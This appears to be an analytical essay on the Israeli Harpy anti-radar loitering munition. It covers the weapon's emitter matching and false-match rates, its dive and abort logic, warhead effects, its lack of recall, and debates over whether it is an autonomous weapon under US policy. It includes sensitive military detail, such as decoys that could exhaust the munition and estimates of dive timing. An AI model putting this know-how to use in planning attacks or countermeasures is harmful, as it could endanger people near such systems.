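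No public source shows that the Harpy's library lists civilian or friendly radars to avoid, and Defense Update's phrase "library of hostile emitters" suggests that it doesn't. Such lists would not be unusual, since the naval textbook says that electronic warfare receivers identify friendly, neutral and enemy emissions, and the Air Force manual has a category of "nonthreat" radars that includes those at airports.

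IAI and its customers would have good reason to keep secret any list of signals that the Harpy does not attack, because an enemy who knew those signals could try to imitate them. Their silence is therefore only weak evidence that no such list exists. Even if one exists, it would protect only the radars whose signals somebody had recorded and entered.

### Ranking and verification

When several signals match, the munition has to choose among them. The Air Force manual separates direct threats, which supply information to a weapon that can destroy an aircraft, from indirect threats, such as long-range early warning radars. This suggests attacking direct threats first, but IAI has not said whether the Harpy ranks radars this way.

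Ranking targets cannot correct a wrong match, and it can make the consequences worse. If a harmless radar fits the entry for a fire-control radar, the munition could rank it above a correctly identified search radar.

Engineers had built these functions into a missile system before the Harpy existed. *BRAZO Test Facility (BRATFAC) System Description* (Hall and Sherman, 1977) describes an experimental American missile designed to attack aircraft by homing on their radars. Its seeker sorted pulses, and the system identified and ranked the threats. It then displayed them to an operator, who could step through them and choose a target before launch. The Harpy does the same kind of sorting and ranking after launch, without an operator reviewing the results.

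Defense Update says the dive begins once the munition has "verified" the target, which is harder to interpret. The seeker might measure the signal again over more pulses. That would reduce random errors, but it would not reveal a mistake in the library or distinguish two radars whose signals are alike. Verification could also mean only that the seeker can track the signal well enough to steer by it, which would not show that the target is the right one. BRAZO had a similar step, locking on to a signal's features and then its direction before the operator could launch.

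The standard Harpy has no camera, so it has to verify a target mainly from the same radio signal that produced the match. An independent check would need another kind of evidence. Watts and Bode report that the Mini Harpy's radar seeker can point a camera at a suspected target so that an operator can look at it and approve the attack. Defense Update wrote in the 2000s that IAI was already proposing follow-on systems that would allow visual identification.

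### How often would a match be wrong?

Even an accurate seeker can produce a high share of wrong matches if hostile radars are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the seeker can receive 10 hostile radars and 200 other emitters. It correctly matches 95 per cent of the hostile radars and wrongly matches 0.5 per cent of the others. On average, it will find

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct matches

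and

200 × 0.005 = 1 wrong match.

So about 10 per cent of matches (1 in 10.5) are wrong. If nine of the ten hostile crews switch their radars off, the expected number of correct matches falls to 0.95, while the expected number of wrong ones remains 1. About half of the matches are then wrong, although the seeker is as accurate as before. If the tenth crew also switches its radar off, any match is wrong, and the chance of at least one among the 200 other emitters is about 63 per cent, assuming independent errors.

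In general, with H hostile radars, N other emitters, a detection rate d and a false-match rate f, the share of matches that are wrong is

fN / (fN + dH).

The last case is realistic for the Harpy, because the weapon is meant to frighten hostile radar crews into switching off their transmitters. The better it does this, the fewer hostile radars it has left to find, while most other transmitters carry on as usual because their operators may not know that a munition is overhead. To keep wrong matches down to 1 per cent with only one hostile radar transmitting, the seeker in the example would need a false-match rate of about 1 in 21,000.

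A wrong match doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong attack. Each munition can attack only once, and if it ranks its matches, it may rank a real fire-control radar higher. But when the hostile radars aren't transmitting, the wrong match may be the only one.

The example assumes that errors are independent, as they would be if they came from random noise. A munition that passes the same emitters four times would then have four chances to make a mistake about each, and the expected number of wrong matches would rise from one to about four. If errors instead come from a real similarity between two types of radar, further passes add few wrong matches, but every radar of the harmless type will match, perhaps every time. A customer could test for this kind of error before a war by comparing the library with recordings of other radars in the region. It is not known whether any Harpy user does.

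The crew can also limit the number of other emitters, N, by choosing a search area with few of them in or near it. N might be close to zero over open desert but could be well over 200 around a large city or a busy port.

### What the Harpy NG's seeker adds

The Harpy NG's seeker covers lower frequencies than the original's to deal with "all types of air defence radars", as IAI put it in 2016. Defense Update linked the change to a "migration" of modern target-acquisition and fire-control radars to lower bands.

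Neither gave figures for the frequency range. The ranges in circulation, credited to a 2016 FlightGlobal report, are 2 to 18 gigahertz for the original Harpy and 0.8 to 18 gigahertz for the NG. IAI has not confirmed them in its published material. The original's range looks plausible because it is close to that of its Chinese copy, the ASN-301, which targets radars between 2 and 16 gigahertz, according to Israel Defense's *China Unveils a Harpy-Type Loitering Munition*.

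The extra 1.2 gigahertz matters because many long-range surveillance radars operate between 1 and 2 gigahertz. Lower frequencies suit long-range search, and they also help against stealth aircraft, whose shapes and coatings generally work best against shorter wavelengths. If the published figures are right, the original Harpy could not home on radars in that band.

IAI's "all types" would still be an exaggeration, because an NG with a lower limit of 0.8 gigahertz could not receive signals from some early warning radars. Germany's Freya early warning radar transmitted at 0.125 gigahertz in the Second World War, according to the Air Force manual, and some modern early warning radars use the same part of the spectrum.

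Lower frequencies also make it harder to measure direction with a small seeker. A common method compares the signal at two antennas a distance s apart. If the signal arrives at an angle θ from straight ahead, the wave at one antenna lags behind the wave at the other by a phase difference of

2πs sin θ / λ,

where λ is the wavelength. The wavelength is 15 centimetres at 2 gigahertz and 37.5 centimetres at 0.8, so the same angle produces a phase difference 2.5 times smaller. With the same antennas and the same measurement error, the direction would be 2.5 times less accurate. IAI may have got round this with a different antenna design, as the NG has a different airframe, but it has not described one.

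The wider band includes more transmitters of every kind, including air traffic control equipment. If the number of other emitters in the earlier example rose from 200 to 400 and the number of hostile ones stayed the same, the share of wrong matches would rise from about 10 to 17 per cent. A better processor could offset that, and IAI says it improved the seeker as well as extending its frequency range. The company has published no measure of how well either version distinguishes between radars.

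### Radars that the library does not contain

Much recent research on identifying transmitters uses machine learning. None of the studies below tested the Harpy, and IAI's published descriptions do not mention such methods. The studies do show which parts of the problem engineers still consider difficult.

A receiver in the field will encounter transmitters that its designers never recorded. *From Identification to Discovery* (2026) distinguishes closed-set identification, which assumes that every signal comes from a known device, from open-set recognition, which allows for unknown ones. A closed-set program trained on twelve transmitters will assign a thirteenth to one of the twelve, because those are its only possible outputs. *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) deals with the open-set case and points out that there is little or no labelled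 data for training a system to recognize unknown transmitters.

A library with fixed ranges avoids the crudest form of this error, since a signal outside every range matches nothing. But an unlisted radar's signal can still fall inside a range by coincidence. A more cautious system could label doubtful signals as unknown and ignore them, but it would then also ignore new enemy radars, including those that had changed their signals to avoid matching the library. These may be the radars the attacker most wants to destroy.

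Other researchers are trying to recognise individual transmitters of the same type by tiny imperfections in their hardware. In principle, this could distinguish an enemy's radar from an identical friendly one. In *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) recorded radar pulses from 12 software-defined radios, general-purpose transmitters that a computer can program to imitate a radar. They recorded two kinds of pulse in three sessions over two days, and changed the radios' operating temperature before one of the sessions.

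Their best program, a neural network, scored above 0.98 out of 1 when the signal was 25 decibels above the noise, or about 300 times as strong. The score, called macro-F1, combines how many of each transmitter's pulses the program recognises with how often its identifications are right. When the signal was only as strong as the noise, the program did little better than guessing. The program was trained and tested within a single session, so these first results do not show whether a radio's fingerprint is still recognisable the next day or at another temperature. All 12 transmitters were also known in advance.

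Given the noise result, a munition would struggle to use this method from far away. A radar's signal becomes four times as strong, a gain of about 6 decibels, each time the munition halves its distance. To gain 25 decibels, the munition has to reduce its distance by a factor of about 18. If the signal was only as strong as the noise at 90 kilometres, the munition would have to approach to about 5 kilometres, which takes more than 40 minutes at the Harpy NG's reported speed. The radar would have to be transmitting when the munition got there, and somebody would need to have recorded that particular radar beforehand.

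## What happens in the final dive, and what can stop it?

According to Defense Update, once the Harpy has verified a target, it dives almost vertically, homes on the radar's signal and detonates its warhead just above the antenna. If the radar stops transmitting before then, the Harpy can break off the attack and return to its patrol.

### From patrol to dive

A near-vertical dive has to start almost directly above the target. A dive from 15,000 feet (4,570 metres) at 80 degrees to the ground begins only about 800 metres to one side of the radar. If the seeker first detects the radar from 50 kilometres away, the munition needs about 25 minutes at 120 kilometres an hour to get into position. This approach gives a radar crew far more time to switch off than the dive itself does, but no public source describes it.

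The dive may not always be so steep. IAI advertises a "vertical angle of strike capability", but its American partner, Palladyne AI, offers "shallow or steep dive profiles". A shallow dive can begin sooner, which would help against a radar that may soon go silent. At 20 degrees, a dive from 15,000 feet starts 12.6 kilometres away and might take two or three minutes. If the munition instead flew on until it was over the radar and then dived steeply, it would take more than six minutes.

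At an assumed 400 kilometres an hour, or 111 metres per second, a vertical dive from 15,000 feet lasts

4,570 / 111 = 41 seconds.

The assumed speed is close to the Harpy's top speed, which The Aviationist gives as 225 knots (417 kilometres an hour). The munition enters the dive below top speed, so the real dive would take at least a few seconds longer. It could also be much shorter, because the Harpy does not have to patrol that high. Naval News' *Loitering Munitions*, a sponsored article about IAI's products, says the Harpy and Harop can operate at low altitude, even below the clouds. From 1,000 metres, the same dive lasts nine seconds.

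### Why it attacks from above

IAI emphasises that most air defence systems have a blind spot directly overhead, according to The Aviationist. If a radar covers only up to 60 degrees above the horizon, its blind spot is a cone with a radius of about 2.6 kilometres at 15,000 feet. The radar cannot detect a munition diving inside the cone, but the munition has to cross the radar's coverage to get there, and a second radar a few kilometres away may still detect it.

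A search radar sends little energy straight up, so the diving munition has to home mainly on what the antenna leaks outside its main beam. The short distance makes up for this. A signal is about 480 times stronger at 4.57 kilometres than at 100, so leakage 480 times weaker than the main beam would be as strong at the seeker as the main beam was at 100 kilometres.

A steep dive also makes the attack more accurate. If the warhead goes off five metres too high or too low in a 20-degree dive, it is about 14 metres too far back or forward horizontally. In an 80-degree dive, the same error moves it less than a metre. Trees and buildings are less likely to block a steep dive.

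The burst above the target suits an antenna because an antenna is broad, delicate and hard to protect. The crew can armour a cabin but not the antenna's face, since metal thick enough to stop fragments would also block the radio waves. An airburst can spread blast and fragments across the whole structure, while a warhead that explodes in the ground beside the vehicle loses much of its energy to the soil. Defense Update says the aim is to do the most damage to the antenna and "surrounding facilities", which would include cables, generators and control cabins.

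Defense Update is the only source for this detail. Ynetnews writes that IAI's loitering missiles "collide with" their targets, but that loosely describes the whole family and may not be meant to exclude a burst a few metres up. IAI has not described the Harpy's fuze, the device that sets off the warhead.

### What the warhead endangers

The warhead figures of 32, 23 and 15 kilograms remain hard to reconcile. SIPRI mentions payloads of up to 32 kilograms for large loitering weapons, but it cites earlier work by Gettinger, who is also the source of the 32-kilogram figure, so it doesn't independently support that figure. StrategyPage's 23 kilograms looks even more like a mix-up with the Harop, which carries a 50-pound (23-kilogram) charge according to The War Zone's *Meet Israel’s ‘Suicide Squad’ of Self-Sacrificing Drones*.

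Ynetnews writes that the Harpy NG's warhead carries 15 kilograms "of explosives", like those of earlier models. Perhaps the explosive alone weighs 15 kilograms and the original Harpy's whole warhead, including its casing, weighs 32. That would reconcile two of the figures, though no source confirms it.

For people nearby, the disagreement matters less than it seems to. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the charge. One kilogram of TNT in the open can rupture eardrums up to roughly five metres away, so a charge of W kilograms can do so up to about

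5 × ∛W metres.

| Charge, if all of it were TNT | Eardrum injuries possible up to about |
|---|---|
| 15 kg | 12 m |
| 23 kg | 14 m |
| 32 kg | 16 m |

Fragments are dangerous much farther out. A standard American 155-millimetre artillery shell contains about seven kilograms of explosive, and its fragments can kill people 50 metres away. The shell has a heavy steel case, so it is only a rough guide to the Harpy. Watts and Bode list the Harpy's warhead only as high-explosive. European Security & Defence's *Loitering munitions update* (2022) says that larger loitering munitions carry fragmentation warheads for area targets and shaped charges for armoured ones. A shaped charge concentrates the blast in one direction. Fragmentation is better suited to an antenna, so the Harpy probably has a fragmentation warhead.

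The danger to the crew depends on the type of radar. The Soviet-designed Osa carries its radar, missiles and crew on a single vehicle, so a burst above the antenna is only metres from the people inside, and the missiles may also burn or explode. The crew of an American Patriot battery controls its radar from a separate vehicle and may escape unhurt. That separation does not protect guards, mechanics or passers-by near the radar, and an air burst can reach people behind low cover that would shield them from an explosion on the ground.

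Bode and Watts warn of the "wide area effects" of loitering munitions, meaning either that one warhead affects a wide area or that explosions could occur anywhere within one. The second meaning fits the Harpy better. Its warhead is small compared with most aircraft bombs, but the people who launch it do not know where in a search area of perhaps thousands of square kilometres it will strike. They therefore cannot check beforehand who is within 50 metres of that spot, which matters for the legal test of proportionality.

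### When the radar goes silent

Not every attack ends in an explosion over a radar. The published accounts describe these outcomes:

| Situation | What the munition does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The radar keeps transmitting | Dives and detonates | All accounts; the burst above the target only in Defense Update |
| The radar goes silent during the attack | Breaks off and resumes its patrol | IAI, quoted by Watts and Bode; Defense Update; The Aviationist |
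| The primary target is not there | Attacks a secondary target or crashes in a preset area | Ynetnews, on the Harpy NG |
| It finds no radar at all | Destroys itself over a designated area | Defense Update |

The second outcome is well supported. Watts and Bode quote an earlier version of IAI's website that listed "Abort attack in case of target shut down" as a feature and said the munition then returns to its loiter pattern. IAI's current brochure and web page do not mention this, but both are short, so IAI may have cut the detail. Defense Update says the munition "can" abort, whereas The Aviationist says it does so automatically. Defense Update's wording could also describe an option that the crew sets before launch.

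The munition cannot treat every gap in the signal as a shutdown, because a rotating radar's beam points away from it for most of each turn. If the software waited five seconds before treating the radar as shut down, the munition would fall another 555 metres at the assumed speed. IAI has not published how long the software waits.

There must also be a height below which the munition can no longer pull out. Turning from a vertical dive to level flight at speed v with sideways acceleration a costs a height of about v²/a. At 111 metres per second and three times the acceleration of gravity, that is

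111² / 29.4 = 420 metres,

or roughly the last four seconds of the dive. The Harpy's airframe may tolerate more or less than this. A crew that switches off after that point will probably be hit anyway, because the munition is already falling almost straight towards the antenna.

If the munition pulls out of its dive, it is low but still close to the radar, so the crew has to keep the radar off or risk another attack. Watts and Bode report that Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, which some analysts call a near-copy of the Harpy, can loiter for more than 500 kilometres after losing a signal, in case the radar comes back on. Flying that distance at the Harpy NG's reported cruising speed would take over four hours.

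### Other ways a flight can end

SIPRI also describes the fallback to a secondary target, but its footnote cites the same Ynetnews report on the NG, so it adds no independent support.

Self-destruction is better established, since SIPRI says most loitering weapons cannot be recovered and destroy themselves if they find no target. The Harpy has no landing gear or parachute, so once launched it must either explode or crash. According to The Aviationist, IAI left them out to save weight, cost and complexity, and fitted simple landing gear only to recover test prototypes.

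Defense Update's "self destruct" suggests that the warhead explodes, while Ynetnews says the NG will "crash", which could leave live explosives on the ground. The location is also uncertain. If the munition's navigation has drifted by 17 kilometres, as it could after nine hours without satellite signals in the earlier example, it will end its flight 17 kilometres from the place the crew chose.

An enemy can also shoot the munition down. It cruises more slowly than many light aircraft, and a gun crew that sees it can fire without radar. A cheap decoy transmitter that imitates a radar could also draw an attack, using up the Harpy's only warhead. Defense Update claims that conventional countermeasures are not useful against the Harpy, but it bases this on the munition's unpredictable route, which does not rule out guns or decoys. No source describes what happens to the warhead if gunfire or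 an engine failure brings the munition down early.

### Can anyone call it back?

An operator probably cannot stop the original Harpy's final dive. IAI calls the weapon "fire and forget", and none of its published descriptions of the standard version mentions a data link or a recall command. FlightGlobal reported that a version with a data link and a camera was in development, which also suggests that the standard version had neither, since IAI would hardly have needed to add them otherwise. Watts and Bode list the data link among the Harpy's upgrades, but that shows only that IAI worked on one, not that any air force received it.

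The Harpy NG is harder to judge. The operator mode that SIPRI lists would require a data link, but IAI's current material describes the Harpy as "fully autonomous" and mentions no other mode. A customer could have ordered a link that IAI does not advertise. According to The Aviationist, the Harpy and Harop share a ground control shelter, so some of the equipment for a link would already be in place. But the same article describes a two-way link only for the Harop.

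The lack of a recall command matters more for the Harpy than for a fast missile. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that the damage a failing system can do depends partly on how long it runs before a person can correct it. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* puts the HARM missile's flight at about four and a half minutes and the Harpy's search at two and a half hours, and other sources give the Harpy far longer. If a ceasefire begins an hour after launch, or the crew discovers a mistake in the emitter library, a Harpy without a data link will continue its mission. Each munition can attack only once, but a full battery of the original version could have 54 in the air with the same mistake.

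As the Harpy dives, its seeker gets a stronger signal and a more precise direction, which may help it hit the antenna or even recheck the match. But the standard version still cannot detect people beside the transmitter, because it has no camera and radio pulses carry no information about them.

If an ambulance stopped next to the radar 20 seconds before impact, a Harop operator watching the video could call off the attack. The Aviationist says that the Harop's abort function exists partly to avoid such harm. The Harpy would keep receiving the radar's pulses and continue its dive. It would break off if the radar's crew happened to switch the radar off for maintenance at that moment, even though this would not change whether the radar was a legitimate target.

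The Aviationist uses "abort" for both weapons, which makes the Harpy's version sound more like a safeguard than it is. The Harpy's abort protects radars whose operators switch them off in time. Trained military crews who suspect an attack are the most likely to do that, while an operator with no reason to expect an attack would leave the radar on.

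## Which targeting decisions do people make, and which does the munition make?

Before launch, people decide to attack, choose which types of radar to target, and set the area and period. During the flight, the Harpy picks the individual radar, times the attack and breaks it off if the signal stops. The table covers the standard version, which has no publicly known data link.

| Decision | Who or what makes it | When | With what information |
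|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to attack | A commander | Before launch | Intelligence on enemy air defences, and the plan for the wider operation |
| Types of target | The people who prepare and load the emitter library | Before launch, partly from much older recordings | Recorded radar signals and analysts' judgments about them |
| Search area | A commander or the crew | Before launch | Suspected positions of air defences |
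| Period | A commander or the crew, within the limits of the fuel | Before launch | The timing of other operations |
| Number of munitions | A commander or the crew | Before launch | The expected number of radars and the munitions available |
| The particular radar | The munition | In flight, possibly hours after launch | Received signals and the emitter library |
| Order of targets | People probably set priorities, which the munition applies | Before launch, then in flight | The priorities and whatever signals the seeker is receiving |
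| Moment of attack | The munition | In flight | A match that it has verified |
| Abort | The munition | During the attack | Whether the radar is still transmitting |

There is no published account of who decides the number of munitions or the order of targets, so those two rows are inferences from how the battery works.

Several people share the choice of target types, from the analysts who recorded a radar's signal, perhaps years earlier, to the crew that loads its library entry. The commander who orders the attack presumably knows which fire-control radar the munitions will search for, but may not know how closely a signal must resemble that radar's.

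Suppose a crew launches a Harpy NG at 2 a.m. towards an area where intelligence has placed two missile batteries. A third battery arrives at 6 a.m. and switches on its radar at 9 a.m., and the munition attacks it. People had decided to attack radars of this type in this area that morning, but nobody on the launching side knew that this one was there. By 9 a.m. the crew may also have learned something relevant, such as that friendly troops have captured a battery, but without a data link the crew cannot change the attack in response. The munition can still change course, but only in response to radio signals.

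### How a HARM attack differs

The American HARM missile also homes in on radar signals without help after launch. Scharre writes in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* that its type of seeker may work in much the same way as the Harpy's. In his view, the main difference is that someone who fires a homing missile has chosen a specific target, while someone who launches a Harpy knows only that it will attack radars that meet its programmed criteria.

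Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, connect this difference to flight time. They give HARM a range of 90 kilometres and a speed of at least 1,200 kilometres an hour, so its flight lasts at most

90 / 1,200 = 0.075 hours, or four and a half minutes.

For the Harpy, the calculation uses a range of 500 kilometres and a speed of 185 kilometres an hour, which gives a flight time of 2.7 hours, or 36 times as long. With the nine hours reported for the Harpy NG, the ratio is 120.

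A radar vehicle driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers three kilometres during the HARM's flight and 108 kilometres during the Harpy's 2.7-hour flight. A battery that needs five minutes to pack up cannot leave before the HARM arrives, so the pilot's information at launch is still mostly accurate at impact. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that the HARM is useful only against a specific radar, because it has no time to search for another.

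That conclusion fits some ways of using HARM better than others. In its target-of-opportunity mode, the seeker detects a radar while the missile is still attached to the aircraft. The crew sees the detection on a display, chooses that individual radar while it is transmitting, and fires minutes before impact.

In the prebriefed mode, the crew fires towards a position known from intelligence, even if the radar there is not transmitting. In flight, the missile searches for the type of signal it was programmed to detect. Crews can use this mode pre-emptively, timing a missile to be in the air while strike aircraft pass, in case the radar comes on. A missile that finds nothing may still have kept a radar crew silent for a few minutes, so the claim that such a missile is useless without a specific target is too strong.

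The prebriefed mode can also leave the final choice of radar to the seeker. If the battery has moved and another radar of the same type is transmitting nearby, the missile may home on that radar instead. In that case, a person chose a place and a type of signal, as a Harpy crew does.

A prebriefed HARM is normally fired at a radar that somebody believes is at a known site, and it can search only the ground ahead of it for a few minutes. Hitting a different radar is an error for a HARM, but the Harpy is designed to attack even radars that nobody knew about.

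A Harpy crew could make the munition work rather like a slow HARM by drawing a small search area around one known battery and loading only that battery's radar signature. Scharre makes a similar point about the American sensor fuzed weapon, which scatters small heat-seeking charges over a group of vehicles. He does not count it as autonomous, because the pilot has picked the group. But if a pilot released it blindly over an area, he writes, it would be selecting its own targets.

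Tacit Rainbow, a loitering anti-radar munition, was a closer American equivalent to the Harpy than HARM is. According to Scharre and Horowitz, the United States developed Tacit Rainbow but never deployed it. It did have a loitering anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile in the 1980s, which it withdrew in the 1990s.

### Is the Harpy an autonomous weapon system?

Scharre and Horowitz sort weapons by the role people play in choosing specific targets. A human "in the loop" decides on each target or group of targets. A human "on the loop" watches the weapon pick targets and can stop it. When humans are "out of the loop", nobody can monitor the weapon and halt it. Scharre and Horowitz put the Harpy in this last category. In 2015 they called it the only operational loitering munition they could find, but they reserve that term for weapons that search for their own targets. Their definition excludes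 the camera-guided Harop.

The best-known official definition of an autonomous weapon system is in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system can engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

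The case for calling the Harpy autonomous follows this wording closely. No operator intervenes after the crew launches a standard Harpy. If the munition receives signals from five matching radars, it attacks one of them, and no person has chosen which. It has therefore selected and engaged a target. Scharre lists the Harpy among the few weapons that do this with lethal force. His reading carries weight because he led the working group that drafted the original directive (Scharre 2023, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, introduction). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) slightly more cautiously calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

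On this view, "select" could cover too much. Any homing missile that finds its target after launch selects a signal in some sense. Scharre and Horowitz describe a German torpedo from the Second World War that ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. If that counts as selecting a target, autonomous weapons are more than eighty years old and the category is too broad to be of much use.

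To exclude these weapons, Scharre and Horowitz define an autonomous weapon more narrowly, as one meant to choose and attack targets that no person has specifically decided to attack. This definition excludes the torpedo, because its crew had picked the ship, but includes the Harpy, because its crew has not picked the radar. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that a loitering munition falls outside the US definition if it waits for the right moment to attack a target that a person has already chosen, so loitering alone does not make a weapon autonomous.

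Defenders of the Harpy's use can reply that a commander has already made the targeting decision. On this view, "attack any radar of this type in this area this morning" is a decision about targets, and the munition only carries it out. Commanders often decide this way. An officer who orders artillery fire on a position does not choose which vehicle each shell will hit, and one who lays a minefield does not know which ship will set off a mine. Missile fire-control radars also have hardly any civilian use. If the library describes the radar type correctly and the area contains only enemy forces, a person may have nothing left to judge about each radar.

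This argument is stronger because a person may add little in an ordinary attack. Scharre describes a pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. A computer has identified the aircraft, mostly from radar data, and the pilot has no picture of it. A HARM crew reading a label on a display is in a similar position, because the label comes from a signal comparison like the one the Harpy makes.

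But the pilot in that example also considers the aircraft's height and speed, whether it answers an electronic request to identify itself, and the overall situation. A HARM crew may know that its own side has a radar of the same type nearby. The Harpy's planners cannot check an individual target in these ways because they do not know which radar the munition will attack. The comparison with mines is also imperfect because, as Scharre and Horowitz point out, a person usually knows where a mine is, and the mine stays there.

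The dispute is over whether "any radar of this type in this area" is a specific target group under the directive. If it is, an operator has selected the group and the Harpy might count as semi-autonomous. Just Security quotes the Pentagon's examples, which include "a particular formation of enemy tanks", and infers from the word "particular" that a class as broad as "any armored vehicle" may not qualify. The Pentagon has not said how narrowly a group must be defined.

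Just Security tests the definition with a hypothetical case. Aerial reconnaissance detects a tank formation, and a brigade launches a drone swarm at it 20 minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether the swarm may search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The problem is worse for a Harpy, because it may still be searching hours after launch and its crew usually did not start with a known formation.

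The first view is the better reading of the directive, at least for a Harpy searching a wide area. It is hard to say that an operator selected a group of radars when the group can grow after launch, including by radars that nobody knew existed. The second view is right that people chose the class of target, the place and the time, and those choices remain theirs even if the weapon is called autonomous.

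### Does choosing the area and time give people enough control?

Bode and Watts are less concerned with the label than with human control, which they argue weakens when a weapon targets by sensor over long periods and wide areas. The people who launch the weapon have to approve an attack whose circumstances they cannot know, and the longer and wider the search, the less accurately they can predict those circumstances.

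A simple model shows how quickly this grows. Suppose that unexpected radars that fit the library appear at a steady rate r, per square kilometre and per hour. The expected number in an area A over a time T is then

N = r × A × T.

Take an invented rate of one such radar per 10,000 square kilometres per day. A Harpy NG that patrols the 50-kilometre square in the earlier example for seven hours and twenty minutes can expect

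(2,500 / 10,000) × (7.33 / 24) = 0.08,

or about one unexpected radar for every 13 missions. If a HARM's seeker covers 100 square kilometres for its whole flight of four and a half minutes, the figure is 0.00003, about 2,400 times smaller. Some of the unexpected radars would be legitimate targets and some would not. In either case, nobody would have considered them individually before the attack.

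Defenders of the Harpy can also use the model, because the crew can choose A and T. A one-hour patrol over a square ten kilometres on each side reduces the expected number to 0.0004. They can therefore argue that a commander who limits the search to a short time and a small area keeps a good deal of control, even without a data link.

Two things weaken the answer. The seeker may detect radars well beyond the search area, and no public source shows that the Harpy rejects them, so the real A could be much larger than the one on the crew's map. A short patrol over a small area also gives up much of what customers pay for, the ability to wait for hours when nobody knows where the radars are. Bode and Watts's objection therefore applies most strongly to long patrols over large areas, where the Harpy is most useful.

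### What the US directive requires, and its revision

Classifying a weapon as autonomous does not make it illegal or bar the US military from buying it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that the 2012 version of the Defense Department's directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, but did require senior officials to review the weapons unless they were exempt. CSIS says a US army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements was wrong to say in February 2021 that department policy required a person to authorise each engagement at some point.

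In 2014, Scharre described one exemption from the senior review, for non-lethal, non-kinetic attacks on equipment, such as jamming a radar. The Harpy would not have qualified because it attacks equipment with an explosive warhead. An American Harpy that chose its own targets would therefore probably need the review.

The directive also requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not define "appropriate." According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. One officer could argue that choosing a small area with no civilian radars satisfies the requirement, and another that a nine-hour search does not.

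The directive binds only the US military, not Israel, India or South Korea, but it has become more relevant to the Harpy now that Palladyne AI is trying to sell it to the US Army. Just Security interprets the current policy as not authorising the deployment of any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly denied deploying any.

The rules may also be changing. The latest confirmed version of the directive took effect on 25 January 2023. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to issue an update within 90 days and to review the directive every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Just Security published its article, and it is unconfirmed whether the department met the deadline.

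The memorandum does not say how the definitions should change. Just Security calls on the Pentagon to define "specific target group", which could settle the Harpy's status either way. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets, as well as the drone or munition that carries out the attack. That change would matter more for a Harpy running Palladyne's proposed data-sharing software than for a standard Harpy, which has its sensor, software and warhead in one airframe.

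The Harpy could have more difficulty complying with another passage of the memorandum. That passage calls for the AI that national security agencies adopt to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and "take corrective action as needed". People can do neither after launching a munition without a data link. The passage applies only if software that compares signals with a list counts as AI. The memorandum uses a broad definition from an existing statute, but nobody in government has publicly applied it to the Harpy.

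### Can an operator approve the Harpy's attacks?

SIPRI describes an operator mode for the Harpy NG in which a person would approve each attack during the flight. This is hard to reconcile with IAI's description of the weapon as "fully autonomous".

SIPRI may have confused the NG with the Harop, which does have an operator, or IAI may offer an operator mode as an option it does not advertise. "Fully autonomous" may also describe what the munition can do rather than the only way to use it. Just Security warns that defence contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. The only evidence is a sales brochure and a survey entry. The manufacturer is the better source for the standard product, but the brochure's omission of an operator mode does not prove that no customer has one.

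Whether an NG with both modes would count as autonomous depends on the definition. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets without an operator, so the NG would qualify even when a person was approving its attacks. Scharre and Horowitz define autonomy by what the weapon is "intended" to do, so the label could change with the mode. Just Security similarly describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, as semi-autonomous in practice because its operators still decide whether to attack, although it can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself.

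An operator mode would also add less to the Harpy NG than to a weapon with a camera, because the operator could see at most the munition's position, the signal's direction and the library entry it matched. With that information, the operator could stop an attack after a ceasefire or reject a signal from the direction of a known friendly radar, but could not see who was near the antenna.

The Mini Harpy can attack autonomously or with an operator's approval, and its camera lets the operator see the target before deciding. It flies for only about an hour, so even in autonomous mode the crew's information has less time to go out of date.

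### Has anyone used the Harpy autonomously?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) found it unclear whether armed forces had used such systems in autonomous mode. Bode and Watts express the same doubt about the Harpy. This doubt seems odd because the Harpy has been on sale for decades and its standard version seems to operate only autonomously.

This is partly because a country can own a weapon without using it in war. Several countries have bought Harpys, and their crews may have fired some in training. A training launch at a radar simulator would show that the autonomous mode works, but it would give little evidence of whether any commander has trusted that mode in war, with other people's radars in range.

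The combat record is too vague to show whether a Harpy has selected and attacked a radar without an operator. If a standard Harpy without a data link did attack a radar in war, it almost certainly selected that radar itself, so the main doubt about the original version is whether anyone has used it in combat. The same doubt applies to the NG, but a customer with an operator mode could also have kept a person in control.

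After a strike, an outside observer would have trouble telling whether a person or the munition selected the radar, since the wreckage would look the same. A United Nations report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputed this. Settling such a dispute about a Harpy would require the munition's settings or its crew's testimony, and no owner has published either.

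## How could the Harpy attack a civilian or unintended radar?

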